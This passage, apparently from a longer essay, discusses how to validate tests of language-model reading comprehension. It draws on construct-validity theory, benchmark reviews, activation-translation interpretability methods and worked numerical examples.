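**separation = log [P(right answer | translation of this text) / P(right answer | translation of the similar text)]**

A translation that mentions only that someone lent a book scores zero. Across twelve tasks, the separation rose from 0.6–1.1 early in training to 1.2–2.4 later. The later values mean that the right answer was typically 3 to 11 times as probable with the matching translation as with the other one.

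A causal intervention is a more direct check. In an example Šekrst and Geld describe from the original study, the translation indicated that Claude planned to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the translation, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. A tester could do the same with the menu sentence by editing its translation to make John the giver. But Šekrst and Geld point out that a successful edit may work much like an added instruction in the prompt. It shows that changing the state affects the output, but not that the original translation described the state correctly.

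Researchers can also test the translations on cases where they already know the answer. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a Qwen model 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they asked it again without the mark to find out whether the mark had misled it. They then tested whether another model could tell from the translation if the first model had been misled. In other tests, they looked in the translations for signs that the model knew it had made something up, or for facts about a text's author that it couldn't report reliably when asked.

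All the measures improved early in training. Later, some of them, including how often the translations mentioned a plausible method for solving a mathematics problem, got worse even though the reconstructions kept improving. The reconstruction score is therefore not a reliable guide to which version of a translator to trust.

A translator's answer may also come from the content of the text alone, in which case it gives no evidence of how the model used that text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tested this with earlier translation methods by giving the translator the original text instead of the activations. On some tasks, the activations provided no apparent advantage. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar result for several tools, including the newer translators: none improved on the transcript alone in predicting whether a change to the prompt would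 change the model's behaviour. The comprehension claim depends on whether such changes affect behaviour, which a tester with access to the model can find out by changing the prompt and running it again.

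## What would validate a test as a measure of comprehension?

A tester who has a model's score on a reading test, its score without the passages, its answers to some contrast pairs and a trace of one answer still has to decide whether the test measures comprehension. Psychologists have the same problem with attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reading ability. They call such an attribute a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test score as a measure of the construct.

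A test may cover too little of the construct. A reading test that asks only for names and dates, for example, could give full marks to a model that missed why anything happened. A score may also reflect something other than the construct. When students took the Nelson–Denny reading test without its passages, their scores reflected general knowledge. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) calls these faults construct underrepresentation and construct overrepresentation.

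In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found a likely case of overrepresentation in BBQ, a test of social bias. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might say "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Across 53 models, accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests.

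### Deciding what a reader should grasp

Nobody can tell whether a test covers enough of comprehension without first deciding what there is to comprehend. In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) complained that test makers instead looked for questions that seemed hard. They compared this to training as a sprinter by copying whatever gym exercises look difficult. People who write questions also tend to skip anything obvious, though a machine may well have missed it.

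One proposal is that a reader of a story should at least grasp where things are, what happens when, what causes what, and why the characters act as they do. In one example, a dog called Rover runs out of the door, barks when he feels the rain and runs back in. A reader should know that Rover was in the yard between the two runs, that he barked before going back in, and that he went in because he would rather not get wet. An annotator first writes out such facts, and then someone writes questions about each of them.

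Dunietz and colleagues tried this on two stories from RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese schoolchildren. They wrote 201 multiple-choice questions, asking for each piece of information in at least two ways. XLNet, a leading model at the time, had scored 82 per cent on RACE's own questions. It got 37 per cent of the new ones right, compared with 96 per cent for two people. When credit required answering every version of a question correctly, XLNet's score fell to 20 per cent and the people's to 93 per cent.

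The experiment shows how much a model's apparent comprehension can depend on which questions the test maker thought to ask. The exact figures don't matter much, because there were only two stories and the wrong options were written to be tempting. XLNet is also long out of date.

The list has to suit the test's purpose. Dunietz and colleagues don't list who did what to whom separately, because they expect a reader to need that information to answer the other questions. Someone testing how well a model reads contracts would probably want to ask about it directly.

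### Three accounts of validity

According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, validity in the early twentieth century usually meant a correlation between test scores and an outside criterion. For a reading test, the criterion might be teachers' ratings. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) asked how to validate a test when no criterion is good enough to establish its validity.

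They proposed setting out a network of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to things people can observe, then checking the network's predictions. In their example, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If scores also correlate 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, anxiety is the better explanation.

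A network for comprehension would include many of the predictions that testers already make about contrast pairs and rewordings. It would also include the predictions that models that do well on one reading test do well on others, even when the question format differs, and that reading scores correlate less with scores on tests of factual knowledge than with each other. If two reading tests disagree, though, either test or the idea of comprehension behind them could be wrong, and the correlation alone isn't enough to tell which.

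Cronbach and Meehl also wanted testers to estimate how much of the variation in a test's scores reflects the construct. Suppose creativity is defined as having nothing to do with knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the variation in the test's scores isn't creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with success on a problem that does take creativity, a tentative lower limit for creativity's share is 36 per cent, which would put the true share between 36 and 84 per cent. For a reading test, scores on the questions when the passages are withheld could take the place of arithmetic knowledge. Freedle and Kostin would object that good readers are also better at reconstructing a missing passage, so some of that overlap may be reading ability.

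The psychologists Samuel Messick and Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test rather than of the test itself. On their account, anyone who interprets a score must state each inference that leads from the score to the conclusion, and give evidence for the assumptions behind it. A reading test could justify the conclusion that a model answers questions about news reports well, but not that it understands them or that a law firm can rely on it. Messick also counted the consequences of using a score as part of its validity.

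Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, argue that the concept had become far too complicated. They say that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. Research on validity should therefore study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. By this definition, a comprehension test would be valid if there are internal states that carry the content of a passage, and a model scores lower when those states are missing or wrong.

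### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben argues for Cronbach and Meehl's network. He thinks Borsboom's account is too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have an ability such as reasoning as an internal attribute. He replies that research on what happens inside models, which a defender of the account could cite, has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular city or addition. He also thinks it would be too restrictive for a defender to stop speaking of models' abilities altogether, since such talk helps people predict what models will do. He objects to Messick and Kane's account because it offers little help in saying what the ability is.

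His own proposal starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which describes how reasoning relates to working memory, processing speed and other abilities, and to narrow tasks such as continuing a series of numbers. Researchers would build and check a test for each narrow task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and see whether that score is related to the other abilities as the theory predicts. If it isn't, they should usually suspect the tests first, because methods for making them are still immature.

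This is a reasonable plan for an ability as broad as reasoning, but the comprehension claim is about one input. The claim already specifies what has to be true, so Messick and Kane's account doesn't need to supply a definition. The internal states it involves are also about as narrow as the mechanisms researchers have found. Researchers can get the kind of evidence Borsboom asks for by changing such a state and observing the output, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Claude's preeclampsia features.

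However, it is evidence about only one answer. To show that a whole test is valid in Borsboom's sense, someone would have to make such changes on a fair sample of its items, which is difficult because tracing often fails. The sample would also have to be large, because a model may use different circuits for items that look alike.

Freiesleben quotes another reply from Borsboom, that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". Freiesleben agrees that correlations don't prove a cause, but says we should expect to see them if there is one. Schimmack reports in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that, in practice, few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with such networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben expects quantifying validity this way to be easier with language models, since the same model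 can take any number of tests.

### What test makers do in practice

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading conferences for those that mentioned both benchmarks and language models. A language model screened the results, and the experts read those that remained. Most of the articles were published in the few years before 2025.

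| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines what it is meant to measure | 78% |
| Gives some evidence that it measures this | 53% |
| Compares results with similar benchmarks | 35% |
| Compares results with people | 32% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, and fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27 per cent relied partly on data that was easy to get. The percentages are approximate because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The sample also omits benchmarks that companies publish without peer review.

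Bean and colleagues recommend that test makers define what they want to measure, keep unrelated demands out of the test, and choose items that represent the whole task. Anyone who reuses old data should report its weaknesses. Test makers should also check whether models have seen the items in training, report uncertainty, study the errors, and explain why the test is a valid measure.

Bean and colleagues apply this advice to GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its developers wrote that the problems take both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the score doesn't distinguish errors in reading from errors in reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest rating how much of each skill every problem requires. They also found that the developers hadn't analysed the errors, which might have shown how often misreading caused them.

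### Ability, model size and test format

Scores on two reading tests can correlate across models simply because large models tend to do better than small ones on almost everything. In a 2023 study of 29 models, Ryan Burnell and colleagues looked for a few underlying abilities that would explain the scores on many tests. They labelled the most important one "Comprehension", but it also affected scores on tests of factual knowledge and deduction, and it correlated 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspects that it was mostly a stand-in for size.

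Kearns's own statistical model keeps size, ability and error apart. In its simplest form, with one ability, it has two equations:

**score = loading × ability + error**

**ability = weight × log(model size) + remainder**

The loading is how strongly a particular test depends on the ability. The error covers anything specific to that test, such as confusing instructions. The remainder allows two models of the same size to differ in ability. Kearns also adjusts the scores for guessing and for their tendency to rise with model size along an S-shaped curve.

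The data came from 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what model size alone would predict. A standard analysis without size yielded one dominant ability, which accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation across tasks. The new statistical model yielded two large abilities, accounting for 41 and 36 per cent, and a smaller one accounting for 14 per cent.

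Kearns concludes that size created the illusion of a dominant ability. But a version that included the S-shaped curve and left out size split the variation almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14 per cent, so the curve seems to account for most of the difference. The new model also predicted scores on held-out tasks with a lower average error than the main alternative (1.16 compared with 1.47), though the improvement was not statistically significant. Kearns does not claim that the abilities cause the scores.

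The results also count against taking the network from human psychology. Kearns notes that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to sort a set of benchmarks by the abilities in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but couldn't get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben allows for this, since he regards the human theory as only a starting point.

Desai and colleagues found that models ranked about as similarly on two tests with different ability labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", as on two tests with the same label. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a label. The formats were multiple choice, free answers that had to match a key, and free answers that a language model graded.

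Two reading tests might rank models in the same order because both depend on model size or because both use multiple choice. A tester can make these explanations less likely by comparing models of similar size on tests with different formats. The results would still only describe differences between models. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, warn that an ability that explains differences between people doesn't necessarily explain what happens within one person. To find out what happens within one model, the tester has to compare its performance on different passages.

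### From a score to a conclusion

Here is how Kane's approach might work for a single model. In a hypothetical test, the model reads 25 new passages, answers four questions about each in its own words, and gets 92 of the 100 answers right. The conclusion that it understood these passages depends on at least five inferences.

| Inference | Assumption | A study that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| From the marks to correct answers | The marking is accurate | Compare the marks with a reliable standard, as Chandak and colleagues did |
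| From these questions to the content of the passages | The questions cover the content fairly | List the content first, as Dunietz and colleagues did, and write new questions from the list |
| From correct answers to use of the passages | The answers didn't come from general knowledge, memory or a shortcut | Withhold the passages, as Kaushik and Lipton did, and also change single facts in them |
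| From the average to each passage | The errors are spread evenly | Score every passage separately |
| From use of the content to internal states that carry it | Such states produced the answers | Change a state and see whether the answer changes to match, as Lindsey and colleagues did |

Suppose people check the marking and find that two of the answers marked right were wrong, which leaves 90 right answers. The tester then lists the content of the passages and notices that hardly any of the questions were about people's motives. She writes 100 new questions from the list, again four for each passage, and the model gets 80 right. The new score is a better estimate of how much of the content the model can report, so she uses the new questions from here on.

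The model answers 20 of the 100 questions correctly without the passages and 80 with them, so it gains 60 of the 80 points it would otherwise have missed, or 75 per cent. The tester also changes one fact in each of the 25 passages so that one of its questions needs a different answer. The model answers that question correctly for both versions of 20 passages. These are good results, but they don't support the same conclusion about every passage.

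Of the 20 wrong answers, 14 concern just five passages. The model got 6 of 20 questions right on those five passages and 74 of 80 on the other twenty. The 80 per cent average hides this difference. She should drop the five passages from the conclusion or look into what went wrong with them.

The last inference requires access to the model's activations. Suppose that for ten of the remaining passages she finds and changes internal states that seem to carry the relevant facts. In seven cases the answer changes as she predicted. The other three are hard to interpret, because she may have changed the wrong state. She can now say that the model used the content of about twenty passages. For seven of them, she also has good evidence that internal states carrying the content produced the answer.

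If the company that runs the model doesn't give her access, she can conclude only that the answers depended on what the passages said. That is enough for many purposes, but it is only part of the claim that the model understood the passages.

### Do three tasks fail on the same passages?

A tester without access to the activations can still look for indirect evidence that different tasks rely on the same internal state. She can have the model translate each passage, paraphrase it, and answer a question about it. All three tasks must depend on the same fact, such as who gave the menu to whom, and a word-by-word translation of the passage must get that fact wrong.

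If a single state that records the giver drives all three outputs, then a mistake in that state should spoil all three. Errors should therefore tend to fall on the same passages. But some passages are harder than others, and a difficult one can cause errors in every task even if the model handles the tasks separately. The tester has to work out how many shared errors to expect from difficulty alone:

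**expected shared errors = sum over all passages of P(translation wrong) × P(paraphrase wrong) × P(answer wrong)**

She can estimate these probabilities from how often other models of similar ability fail on each passage. In this invented example, she has sorted 200 passages into two groups. In each task, Models A and B make the same number of errors.

| Passages | Errors in each task | Expected to be wrong in all three tasks | Model A | Model B |
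|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy ones | 10 | 0.1 | 8 | 0 |
| 100 hard ones | 40 | 6.4 | 33 | 7 |

Without the sorting, she would have used the overall error rate of 25 per cent and expected about three shared errors (0.25³ × 200). Model B's seven would then have looked like a sign of a common state, though difficulty accounts for nearly all of them. Two groups may still be too few. If half of the hard passages have an error rate of 60 per cent and the other half 20 per cent, the expected number of shared errors among them rises from 6.4 to 11.2, which is still far below Model A's 33.

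(The correction can also go too far. Other models may fail on a passage precisely because it is hard to comprehend, and allowing for that removes some of the overlap that she is looking for.)

Model A's errors suggest that the three tasks share a source of error. It could be a faulty representation of who gave what to whom, or it could be a shortcut. A model that always takes the first person mentioned to be the giver would fail on the same passages in every task. The grading could also be at fault. If one language model marks all three outputs and misreads a passage, it may mark all three wrong.

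The tester can check the grading by having people grade the passages that produced shared errors. She should then compare the errors. If the translation, the paraphrase and the answer all have John as the giver instead of the hostess, the errors probably have a common source. If the translation reverses the roles, the paraphrase leaves out the menu and the answer names the waiter, the passage's difficulty may be all the errors have in common. To test whether a common source is a shortcut, she can change the passages so that the giver comes second and see whether the errors depend on the order of the names.

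Model B's results count against the idea that one fallible state causes most of its errors, but they don't show that it failed to understand the passages. It may identify the giver correctly nearly every time and then make separate mistakes in writing French, paraphrasing and answering. Or it may have separate mechanisms for the three tasks, each with its own record of who did what. In either case, a good translation from Model B is weak evidence that it would answer a question about the same passage correctly, so anyone who needs its answers should test its question answering directly.
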